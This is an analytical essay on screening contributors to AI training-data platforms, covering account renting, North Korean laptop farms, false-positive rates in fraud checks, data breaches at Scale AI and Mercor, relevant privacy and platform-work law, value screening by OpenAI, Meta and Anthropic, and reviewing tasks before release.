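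Ride-hailing companies have the same problem even though their drivers meet customers in person. Drivers generally need a valid licence or other ID, insurance and a background check, yet Fortune (2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found a thriving Facebook market for Uber and DoorDash driver accounts. Passengers can compare a driver's face with the picture in the app, but nobody can make that check on an accountant working at home.

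Most people who rent accounts probably want wages they can't get under their own names. AlgorithmWatch's sources describe relatives sharing an account and migrants borrowing one from friends, sometimes for free. But a saboteur could also rent an account in the field he wants to influence, work under a stranger's credentials, and rent another after a ban. The platform would then have only the name of someone in Spain who has never seen the submissions.

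### North Korean remote workers

A much better organised version of the scheme has reached ordinary employers. Thousands of North Koreans trained in information technology get remote jobs under false identities, and their government takes most of their pay. According to Gerut's account for Fortune, teams of four or five, many of them in China or Russia, build a persona from the bought or stolen details of a real person whose identity has been verified. They add an altered photograph and an invented work history. A company that hires the persona posts a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid accomplice keeps the laptop there, where the company expects it to be, and turns it on each morning so that the worker can control it from abroad. A house full of such machines is known as a laptop farm.

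Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm near Phoenix. According to prosecutors, she helped North Koreans use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 311 companies, where they earned $17.1 million. She received about $177,000 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. On average, each identity was used at more than four companies. An employer running its own background check can't easily notice this kind of reuse, but a service used by many employers might.

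Other accomplices lend their own names. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, from Maryland, pleaded guilty to letting North Korean workers use his identity to get 13 jobs. Aidan Raney, who runs a security company, posed as a willing accomplice and found that the recruiters wanted to use his real identity to pass background checks. They also added invented jobs to his résumé. Raney would have passed an identity check, but a call to one of the supposed employers could have exposed the plan.

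The size of the operation is uncertain. The FBI estimates that it raised between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. A panel of experts for the United Nations estimated that it raised $250 million to $600 million a year. Even the lower figure, sustained for five years, would exceed the FBI's maximum. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a security company that hired one of the fake employees itself, guesses that between 1,000 and 10,000 of them are working around the world.

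Gerut names Nike and KnowBe4 as victims, but no AI training platform. Still, the workers take freelance jobs and subcontracts, and training platforms offer remote work, fast hiring and good pay, so there is little reason to think the workers would avoid them. The most immediate harm would be that the company sends money to a sanctioned government, which can breach sanctions even if the company didn't know. Gerut also reports that workers facing dismissal have increasingly tried to steal data and intellectual property, which on a training platform could include a developer's confidential instructions. The workers might also poison training data, but they have monthly earnings quotas and an interest in keeping the job.

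Monitoring software may make these North Korean workers look good. Files from inside the scheme show a boss telling teams to work at least 14 hours a day, six days a week, and some deceived employers have said the North Koreans were among their best employees. Investigators now also see them passing work to developers in India and Pakistan, which adds another person between the name on the contract and the person doing the work. The workers may face beatings or imprisonment if they earn too little. Quietly banning one therefore doesn't resolve the platform's sanctions problem or help someone who may be a victim of forced labour.

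### When most flagged people are innocent

Suppose that a platform has 100,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious, and that its check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. No platform has published such figures, and 90% is generous given that none of the checks above measures intent. It catches 90 malicious applicants and misses 10. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 innocent ones, which is 1,998 people. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is

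$$\frac{0.90 \times 100}{0.90 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{90}{2{,}088} \approx 4.3\%.$$

So if the platform treats a flag as proof, it will be wrong about 96% of the time. Malicious applicants are so rare that even a check with respectable error rates flags mostly innocent people. If 5% of applicants intend to let somebody else use the account (again an invented figure), a check for that with the same error rates produces much more reliable flags, because that problem is more common.

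| Guilty applicants per 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 malicious | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 malicious | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 5,000 account sharers | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |

A platform may therefore detect shared accounts well and still be almost unable to identify saboteurs. It should record suspected account sharing and suspected sabotage separately. Otherwise, someone flagged for an unusual internet connection may come to be regarded as a saboteur.

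People who pass the check are also less likely to be malicious. The 97,912 who pass include 10 malicious people, so the rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. That improvement may not be enough where one person could do serious damage, and submissions still need checking.

A second check that is independent of the first would clear nearly all the innocent people who were flagged. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 malicious applicants again, but only about 40 of the 1,998 innocent ones. Two thirds of those rejected would then be malicious. The second check would also clear nine malicious applicants, bringing the total missed to 19. A platform could assign less sensitive work for a while to everyone who was cleared this way.

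The difficult part is making the review independent of the first check. If the first check reacted to a residential proxy and the reviewer looks at the same connection log, the reviewer will mostly repeat the mistake. A short live conversation about the person's field, or a call to the licensing board, provides new evidence. Such reviews are affordable. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, 2,088 reviews cost $52,200, just over 1% of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

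Appeals are a weaker remedy than second checks because the wrongly flagged person has to start them. Some won't know why the platform rejected them, and others will have found different work by the time it replies. If half of the 1,998 wrongly flagged people give up, 999 stay excluded even if every other appeal succeeds. It would be better to review every serious flag automatically and keep appeals for cases where the review is also wrong.

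An appeal that asks for the passport again suits someone who has rented a genuine identity, because the owner can send another picture. It is harder on a woman whose degree is in her maiden name. Asking the contributor to explain a recent submission would distinguish a stand-in from an owner who has never opened a task. Platforms have a legitimate reason not to reveal every signal, because doing so would help people like Mugo, whose 40 accounts were detected, avoid detection. They can still tell a person that the problem concerns location, identity documents or pasted text, and they can pay for accepted work while they investigate.

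*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that documents Scale left publicly accessible in 2025 included lists of contractors it had "mistakenly banned". Fear of suspension also creates misleading evidence. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, workers learn to keep several accounts so that one suspension won't end their income. A fraud system will then treat the duplicate accounts as a reason to suspend people. Some of those people are breaking the rules, but a fast and fair review would remove part of their motive.

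### Excluding whole countries

Scale's Bulba managers responded to spam partly by restricting contributors by country. Landymore mentions memos and guidelines that called for refusing or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. The argument for this is that sign-up fraud may be more common where the gap between local and Western pay is large, and that some national records are slow or impossible to check. Sanctions law also requires a few country restrictions.

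The objection to banning a country is that an honest Kenyan chemist loses the work because of what other Kenyans did. The ban excludes every applicant from the country, and few of them are malicious. Even if malicious applicants were ten times as common there as in the example, 99% of the people excluded would be innocent. The ban is also less effective against Felix, who has a Spanish proxy, than against the chemist, who applies under her own name.

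Exclusion can also increase the trade in accounts. Remotasks, another Scale platform, shut down in Kenya in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may explain why so many of the people who answered Tudor were Kenyan. They had experience but had lost the legitimate way to use it. If they then rent a Canadian account, the platform can't identify contributors whose names it could otherwise have known. Setting pay by country creates a similar incentive, because an hour of the same mathematics work pays more on an Italian account than on an Indian one.

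A better policy would restrict particular tasks for specific, stated reasons, such as a contract that requires people living in one country or a project with a serious security risk. For everything else, the platform could use stronger checks where documents are hard to verify and accept the extra expense. Uniform pay would remove much of the reason to rent an account, though platforms that save money on cheaper labour won't like it.

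### The danger of keeping the evidence

Contributors prove their identity by giving a platform much of the information someone else would need to impersonate them. The platform must then store that information, or at least process it, safely. Two cases show how this can go wrong.

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been managing projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. Ticong writes that some spreadsheets listed contractors' private Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and that one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, so an outsider might have compromised the screening by moving a name from one list to the other. Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled users' ability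 to share documents publicly from systems it manages.

The breach at Mercor in 2026 involved more sensitive material. Attackers had put malicious code into versions of LiteLLM, a software tool that many companies use. Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that this gave an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded personal information. Mercor emailed people in early April and sent the notice on 25 June. It offered them two years of credit monitoring, which may help with a stolen tax number but not with stolen facial data, since people can't change their faces.

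The amount of data the attackers took is in dispute. A complaint cites reports of 211 gigabytes of candidate records and about three terabytes of video and identity-verification data, including interview recordings and government documents, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm acting for plaintiffs. The plaintiffs haven't proved these totals in court. The hacking group Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

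Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that one lawsuit alleges the breach affected more than 40,000 people. The two descriptions may not conflict, because a company could call 40,000 out of five million (0.8%) a very limited subset, even though it is still many people.

By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions. One accuses Mercor of sharing applicants' background checks with partners in breach of federal rules, according to the Wall Street Journal report *USA* (Bindley, 2026). Plaintiffs also object to computer monitoring, to Mercor passing the resulting data to clients, and to its use of interview recordings to train AI models. Mercor called the claims speculative and strongly disputed them. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reproduces a fuller version of the statement, in which Mercor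 said it takes contractors' privacy very seriously and obeys all relevant laws. Meta paused its work with Mercor during the investigation and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

The breach weakens the case for keeping everything platforms collect, though it doesn't prove that they should stop checking identities. A platform could record that a passport passed a check on a certain date and delete the image, or keep a licence number without the scanned certificate. It might keep an interview recording only until the appeal period ends. Investigators may later want to compare faces across accounts, which deletion would prevent, so a platform ought to decide which records are worth keeping before collecting them.

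Using a specialist identity company means that each platform doesn't have to keep its own copies of contributors' identity documents, but it may create a single, very attractive target for data theft. *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a dark-web service claimed to have more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licence records, and that four proposed class actions against the identity-verification company IDScan followed. The claim is unproved, but if it is true, many people are now at risk because a business once checked their identity.

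### Legal limits on vetting

Legal protection for contributors is uneven. Under four example laws, it depends on where a contributor lives, what kind of data the platform uses and sometimes whether the contributor counts as an employee. Employment status matters a good deal because most contributors on the large platforms are independent contractors.

Article 10 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A contributor's consent alone is therefore not enough. Because the rules differ between member states, a platform that orders the same criminal check for everyone in Europe would need a legal basis in each country.

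Article 10 protects contractors as well as employees. The GDPR covers platforms established in the EU and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. An American platform that tracks the computer of a contributor in Spain plausibly falls under the monitoring rule. It is less clear whether advertising work to her counts as offering a service. The GDPR generally doesn't protect a contributor in Kenya who works for a platform with no establishment in the EU.

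The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers background reports that a company buys from a reporting agency. Before ordering one for employment purposes, the company must inform the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. Because many flags are wrong, this step gives the person a valuable chance to point out that a conviction belongs to someone else with the same name.

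Independent contractors may not get the protections that the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people screened for employment. The Act defines employment purposes as evaluating somebody "as an employee", and some American courts have taken this to exclude contractors, while Federal Trade Commission staff have read it more broadly. Some of the Act's other duties, including the requirement that an agency supply reports only for permitted purposes, don't depend on that definition. A platform's own fraud score generally falls outside the Act if the platform uses it only for its own decisions. If a platform regularly assembles vetting reports and sells them to clients, a court might treat it as a reporting agency, with the duties the Act places on one.

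Under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company must explain in writing why it is collecting a scan of someone's face geometry and how long it will keep it, and must obtain a written release first. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation for damages.

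The Illinois law protects contractors as well as employees. It does not count an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, so any liability would probably come from the numerical scan that face-matching software makes. Courts also ask whether the relevant events took place mainly in Illinois. A contributor who scans her face at home in Chicago has a good argument that they did, but one in Texas would have to rely on Texas law.

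The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to addressing the problem of wrong flags. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees, and several apply from the start of recruitment. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, which would cause problems for an AI interview that claimed to measure honesty by how nervous a voice sounds. It also may not identify someone by searching a database of stored faces, though it may still compare an applicant's face with her own ID where other law allows it.

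Under the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review and should receive an answer within two weeks. These rules would make it harder for a platform to ban 2,000 people by setting a threshold, though a hurried employee could still approve whatever the software recommended without checking it independently.

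The directive covers work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the platform is based. A service like Outlier, which organises paid tasks for clients and uses automated monitoring, appears to fit its definition of a digital labour platform. A company that mainly recruits people for others to manage could more easily argue that it falls outside the definition. Nobody has yet tested these points in court for AI training, and the national laws that implement the directive may also differ. The man who worked on the Italian account from Nairobi would probably have no claim under any of these laws, even though Outlier's records placed him in Italy.

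## Testing contributors' judgement and values

An accountant's licence doesn't show how she will judge an answer about suicide, race or tax avoidance. Developers pay for this judgement whenever they buy preference labels. They have usually tested it by showing applicants examples that their own staff have already judged, and keeping the applicants who mostly agree with the staff. OpenAI and Meta published detailed accounts of using this test in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic published an account of working without it.

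### How OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic chose people

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes four criteria for selecting them. The researchers flagged requests and answers as sensitive if they might provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental material, then measured how often each applicant flagged the same ones. Applicants also ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Applicants then wrote replies to a few delicate requests, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

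OpenAI asked that last question because it wanted a team that could collectively recognise what offends many kinds of people, but for legal reasons couldn't hire by demographic group. The question probably favoured confident applicants, since nobody checked the answers. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

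Meta's procedure for its chat model, described in *Llama 2* (2023), had firmer pass marks and four tests in a fixed order.

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
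| 3 | 31 questions grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Replies to at least 6 of 18 requests | An average above 4 |

To pass the third test, an applicant had to match the Meta team's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). Meta based those answers on responses from several team members, but doesn't explain what it did when they disagreed.

Anthropic was much less selective. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited mainly experienced American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They kept prolific workers who wrote well in conversation with the model, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They mostly let contributors interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

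The training still worked, at least by Anthropic's standard. Models trained to predict these contributors' choices did far better than plain language models on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers wrote those questions, so the result shows that unscreened contributors taught the models roughly what Anthropic wanted, but not that other people would want the same.

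### What developers disclose now

Developers have since disclosed much less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies, and graded how fully they covered ten questions about values and data. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed answers, and only for early models. Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI chose contributors after InstructGPT, in documents up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and nothing about how Meta chose them after Llama 2. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google mentions considering gender, age and ethnic diversity in some Gemini projects, but gives no tests or pass marks. Chalkidis found no account of selection for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

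Chalkidis thinks other causes matter more than secrecy, which is an obvious explanation. Companies now write mainly about new capabilities, may have changed little in how they collect human feedback, and get a growing share of feedback from AI models. As that share grows, there are fewer human opinions to select, but whoever writes the judging model's instructions has more influence.

Researchers who publish datasets still report how they chose people, although they mostly test skill. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took a qualification task, marking passages in machine-written text, and the researchers invited 50 of them to continue. The cut-off was 0.5 on the F1 score, which combines the share of a person's marks that were right with the share of the correct passages they found. ByteDance gave the experts behind *Xpertbench* (2026) a professional exam and a trial task that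 a senior colleague reviewed. It also rejected tasks that depended on subjective preference, but opinion still affected the scoring, because experts later used their professional judgement to give each criterion a weight from 1 to 10.

Korea Telecom tried to make contributors' values irrelevant. Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SURE*, hired workers through a data company without requiring the company to disclose who they were. They reasoned that detailed guidelines would stop anyone's background from affecting the data. For harmful or sensitive requests, a good answer had to refuse or avoid the request and give a reason, and contributors scored answers largely by counting these elements. One such request invites the model to agree that it's right to drop a gay friend. On a literal reading of the scheme, an answer that argues against dropping him without declining the question could score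 0, while a refusal with no reason scores 1 and counts as safe. Contributors have little room to apply their own morals here because Korea Telecom made the moral choice when it wrote the template for a good answer.

### What a matching answer proves

In one of the safety prompts published with *Llama 2*, a user who claims to run an emergency room in New York asks how suicidal people could outsmart him. Suppose a screening test offers two replies. Reply A declines and gives the number of a crisis line. Reply B explains that patients may deny their intentions to go home, and recommends searching belongings and continuing observation. The answer key marks A as correct, because the developer can't verify the user's job and a suicidal person might be asking.

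A psychiatric nurse chooses B. She reasons that emergency staff need this advice, that it would give a patient very little help, and that refusing could lead to a death. She may be wrong, but she has thought carefully and probably knows more about such patients than the person who wrote the answer key.

The nurse's result would also depend on when she took the test, because OpenAI changed its instructions during the InstructGPT project. While collecting training data, it told contributors to put helpfulness first, which favours B. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. These later instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues reproduce, made an exception for much more helpful answers, but not in areas such as medical advice, so they would probably favour A. The nurse could therefore pass during data collection and fail during the final evaluation with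 the same answer.

The contributor disagrees with the developer, but she could learn the developer's policy in ten minutes. If a test showed her the policy and asked her to apply it, she could pass without pretending to share it. To measure her consistency, the developer would have to ask her the same question again next month, or change New York to Chicago in the question and see whether her answer changed too. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes screening that treats agreement between contributors as evidence of consistency, and measures their agreement with experts separately. But several contributors can share a mistake, and one who often disagrees with the others may still be consistent.

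The test does not measure good character, which would show in how the nurse behaved when she could profit from dishonesty without getting caught. A con artist is practised at working out what people want to hear, and might well score higher than her on every part of the test.

Agreement rates are also ambiguous about why people disagree. If a share $p$ of contributors choose the more popular of two answers, the chance that two contributors picked at random agree is

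$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is 0.84, $A$ is 73%, about the rate OpenAI measured among its contributors. They may all have held the same view and chosen the wrong answer by accident 16% of the time, or 16% of them may have firmly held the other view. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but in the second there may be nothing to correct. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because only careless contributors would contradict themselves.

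### The objection to selecting for agreement

A developer that hires people who share its opinions, and then trains a model on those opinions, builds its own morality into the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and they didn't claim that these were the right people to ask.

Selection can also hide disagreement, making a contested question look nearly settled in the developer's data even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants share the developer's view on the question, and that a screening test rejects 24 of the 30 who don't. Only 8% of the remaining 76 hold the minority view, and the chance that two people picked at random agree rises from 58% to 85%.

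Training can then suppress most of what is left. OpenAI trained a scoring model so that the gap between the scores of two answers matched the logarithm of the odds that a contributor would prefer one to the other:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is about 0.4 with a 60:40 split and about 2.4 with a 92:8 split. In both cases A scores higher, so training pushes the model towards it. A penalty for straying too far from the original model limits the effect, but the method isn't designed to give the 40% their answer 40% of the time. For most comparisons OpenAI paid for only one contributor's label, so it usually couldn't detect a split.

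The size of this selection effect in practice is less clear. OpenAI also hired a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors to evaluate the finished model. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contributors, and the two groups preferred InstructGPT to the older model about equally often. Screening therefore didn't produce a visibly more uniform group. However, this wasn't a controlled test, and most of the requests were for ordinary things such as stories and summaries, which would rarely reveal moral differences.

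*BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset about harmful answers, reports that its researchers and contributors disagreed about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers concluded that their own definition of "harmless" was too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they revised their approach. If they had dismissed the contributors who disagreed, they might have kept the bad definition. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes accepting a batch of labels only if the research team agreed with at least 90% of a sample. The team didn't require 100%, partly because that risked adding its own biases.

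Chalkidis cites work by Santurkar and colleagues which found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while models without that training were closer to moderates with lower incomes. Screening may have contributed to this difference, but so may the instructions and the kinds of people who do this work. The comparison can't separate these causes.

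### How raters' backgrounds change their judgements

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) tested how people's beliefs affect what they call toxic. Participants rated social media posts, which included insults against Black people, vulgar language, and harmless posts in African American English. They also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race and free speech. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic.

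A developer that tests applicants on such posts will tend to select by political opinion, even if it doesn't mean to. But some of the disagreement is hard to call reasonable, since a contributor who marks a friendly message as toxic because of its dialect would teach the model to treat speakers of that dialect unfairly.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built *DICES*, a public dataset, to record such differences instead of averaging them out. Many people from different backgrounds judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations, so researchers can see where groups differ.

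For the *PRISM* dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people in many countries. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then talked to several models and scored the answers. The top-rated models varied with who was rating them. But participants chose their own topics, so some of that variation reflects different conversations rather than different standards. By comparison, OpenAI's demographic survey for InstructGPT had 19 respondents, most of them from the United States or Southeast Asia.

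### How much agreement training needs

If contributors split evenly, the logarithm above is zero and the scoring model learns nothing about which answer is better. Developers have also had trouble with contributors whose preferences differed from their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts that in early work on language models, paid contributors' labels didn't match the researchers' goals. A later team improved the match by working closely with its contributors. A developer is entitled to decide that its tax assistant shouldn't insult customers, and to reject an applicant who consistently prefers insulting answers.

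That argument supports requiring some agreement, but probably less than Meta demanded. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, reports that the researchers agreed with one another about which summary was better about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% when they had discussed them. Leaving out the contributors with poor agreement rates didn't improve the scoring model, and other attempts to filter the data generally made it worse. Values matter less in judging summaries than in answering the nurse's question, but Meta's 87% was still higher than OpenAI's researchers reached without discussion.

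A developer could collect several labels for each question that is likely to divide people, and store each label with the contributor's reason. This would be too expensive for the eight-hour tasks described earlier, but a preference label that takes two minutes costs $2.50 at $75 an hour, so three cost $7.50. The developer would still have to decide what the model should do when contributors disagree. The model might describe both positions, for instance, or let customers choose between them.

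The test could also assess contributors' reasons. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers recruited 30 workers, then removed those in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others and those whose written explanations were poor. The nurse would have a better chance if somebody read her explanation. However, the researchers graded explanations on the quality of the writing, which would favour fluent writers and anyone who used a chatbot.

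Developers can also sample contributors for diversity, because a small team can't disagree about things none of its members has encountered. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Where the law prevents hiring by demographic group, a developer can at least recruit in more places and run voluntary surveys to find out who is missing. It should still ask applicants what they think, because ethnicity is a poor guide to a person's opinions on topics such as tax avoidance.

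Written principles make it easier to find out what people disagree about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a proposal to give contributors several rules and have them judge each one separately. The nurse might agree that reply B contains medical information and that the user's identity is unverified, and disagree only about which rule should take priority. Anthropic has trained Claude with a published list of principles it calls a constitution. In an experiment that Chalkidis describes, a model trained on principles from about 1,000 American adults showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. People also disagree about who should have the authority to choose such principles.

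These methods work reasonably well together. A developer could use a fixed answer key for questions on which informed people overwhelmingly agree, and test whether applicants can apply a stated policy to the rest. It could then keep people like the nurse and record their objections.

### Whether a contributor's past matters

Neither OpenAI's four criteria nor Meta's four tests covered applicants' past conduct. That omission would be sensible if reviewers could detect every bad submission, because a contributor's past doesn't change whether a given piece of work is correct.

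Reviewers miss some sabotage, so how far an approved submission can be trusted depends partly on the contributor's history. Suppose that reviewers approve 95% of honest submissions and 20% of sabotaged ones. If one in 1,000 submissions from ordinary contributors is sabotaged, about one in 4,700 of their approved submissions will be sabotaged. If the rate is one in 20 among people whom another platform banned for planting false entries, about one in 90 of their approved submissions will be sabotaged. These figures are invented, but whenever two groups differ in risk before the same review, their risk after it will differ by a similar factor.

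How much a contributor's past misconduct matters depends on the work. A second accountant can check a reconciliation against the bank statement, so reviewers should catch most cheating. Reviewers can check almost nothing about a preference label, because someone bribed to favour one company's products can always claim that he liked the answer better. A history of taking bribes is therefore a good reason not to let him label preferences about products, and a weaker reason to refuse his reconciliations. A conviction for drunk driving has no obvious bearing on either task.

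Offensive opinions are harder to deal with than past dishonesty. The study by Sap and colleagues suggests that a contributor with racist beliefs will rate some posts differently. The developer can test him on such posts without asking about his beliefs. If his ratings are fair, his opinions are no evidence against the rest of his work.

Some people would still refuse to pay him, or the fraudster, however good the work was. A platform can reasonably refuse to do business with someone on moral grounds, but it should state that rule openly and not present it as quality control. If a person's record does bear on the work, a platform could start them on tasks that somebody else can check completely, and offer the rest once their work has passed enough of those checks.

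## Reviewing tasks before people do them

Even a contributor who passes every identity check and test of judgement can receive a task that nobody should have sent out. The client may have no right to use the photographs in it, or the work may upset someone who had no warning. Screening contributors protects neither the people in the photographs nor the contributors themselves from such tasks. Stopping one bad task is also easier than tracking down the 500 submissions it might produce.

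### How a review works

Platforms publish little about how they review tasks, but any careful review has to answer the same few questions. Suppose a company wants contributors to label the mood of each person in 10,000 photographs of faces. The platform should first find out who the company is, who owns it and what it will do with the labels. The intended use matters more than proof that the company exists, which almost any registered business can provide. The maker of an app that sorts holiday pictures and a shop that wants to watch its staff could order identical labels, and nothing in the photographs or instructions would reveal the shop's plan. The shop's system would be illegal in the European Union, where the AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces.

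The platform then compares the instructions with a list of prohibited work, such as opening fake accounts or collecting other people's passwords. Software can search for telltale phrases, or a language model can flag likely violations. Either method will catch a client who states the harm openly, but the mood task would pass no matter who ordered it.

Software can sort tasks by risk to determine which ones a person reads. If a platform releases 10,000 tasks a week and a careful reading takes three minutes, reading them all takes 500 hours and costs $25,000 at $50 an hour. Reading only the riskiest 5% takes 25 hours and costs $1,250. Any dangerous task that the software rates low-risk then goes out unread, so someone should also read a random sample of the low-risk tasks. Reading 1% of them would add less than five hours.

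A reviewer needs to see the material as well as the instructions. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) begins with a composite story about a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations". The description mentions only online chats, but a worker who clicks "Start" finds messages sent to a suicide crisis line. The worker later writes that the task triggered symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and ruined several nights' sleep. A reviewer who had read only the description would have approved the task. When contributors have to find the material themselves, the reviewer can't see it in advance and has to work out what the instructions will lead people to find.

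Contributors then need a warning detailed enough for them to decide whether they can cope with the task before they accept it. They also need to be able to decline without losing money or future work. Someone who reads instructions for 20 minutes at $30 an hour and then declines loses $10, unless the platform pays for reading time. Where tasks disappear within seconds, as some contributors describe, hardly anyone will stop to read a warning.

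### Rules on three platforms

Prolific, which recruits people for academic research as well as AI work, has the most developed warning system of the three platforms compared here. It asks the people who write and post tasks whether the work involves disturbing content or sensitive topics. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), workers can also report a task, which Prolific may then remove. Amazon's Mechanical Turk relies more on restricting who can see a task. For Outlier, press coverage relies on an unnamed source familiar with Scale AI's operations.

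| | Prolific | Mechanical Turk | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking disturbing tasks | The designer switches on a "sensitive content" setting and can add keywords | The designer can require an adult-content qualification, for workers aged 18 or over | A contributor recalls a general promise of no nudity or gore |
| Getting away from a bad task | People can report it for review | Workers have few ways to complain to the designer or Amazon | The source says nobody has to do uncomfortable work |
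| Main weakness | The designer has to recognise the risk | Age says little about what a person can bear | Contributors may not know who the client is |

An adult-content qualification doesn't distinguish between pornography, a car crash and a suicide note. An adult who has just lost a brother may be happy to label pornography but unable to look at a suicide note. A task designer can use Prolific's keywords to make that distinction if they think of the right ones.

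Amazon has also long forbidden tasks that ask workers for identifying details such as an email address. That rule protects workers, but not strangers whose photographs appear in the tasks. Platforms rate workers much more readily than they rate clients. Qian and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk has no built-in ratings for task designers, although the ratings workers receive affect which tasks they can get. A client with a record of misleading descriptions can therefore keep posting tasks to workers who have no official way to learn about that record.

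Some commercial services that sell training data publish even less. Qian and colleagues report that Surge AI, DataAnnotation and Scale's Remotasks control entry through employment or identity checks but say little publicly about how they warn people. The researchers found no common standard across platforms, and it is unclear how well any of these systems works.

### What Outlier's contributors say they did

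In 2026 The Guardian interviewed ten people who had worked for Outlier, which advertises for experts in subjects such as medicine and physics. Seven said going through social media profiles was routine, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation. They matched names and places to pictures from public Instagram and Facebook pages. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* adds that some had to identify relationships between people. One contributor described sorting the people in Facebook photographs, including children, by age.

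Qubit partly blames the quotas. Once contributors had used up the pictures that were easy to find, they had to search further, sometimes in strangers' personal albums. A list of forbidden topics wouldn't catch this problem, because an instruction to find new pictures of people looks harmless while contributors can still take them from places like a newspaper's website. Later contributors need pictures that nobody has submitted yet, and may end up looking through a stranger's family holiday photos. Before releasing such a task, a reviewer should ask where the last few hundred pictures will come from.

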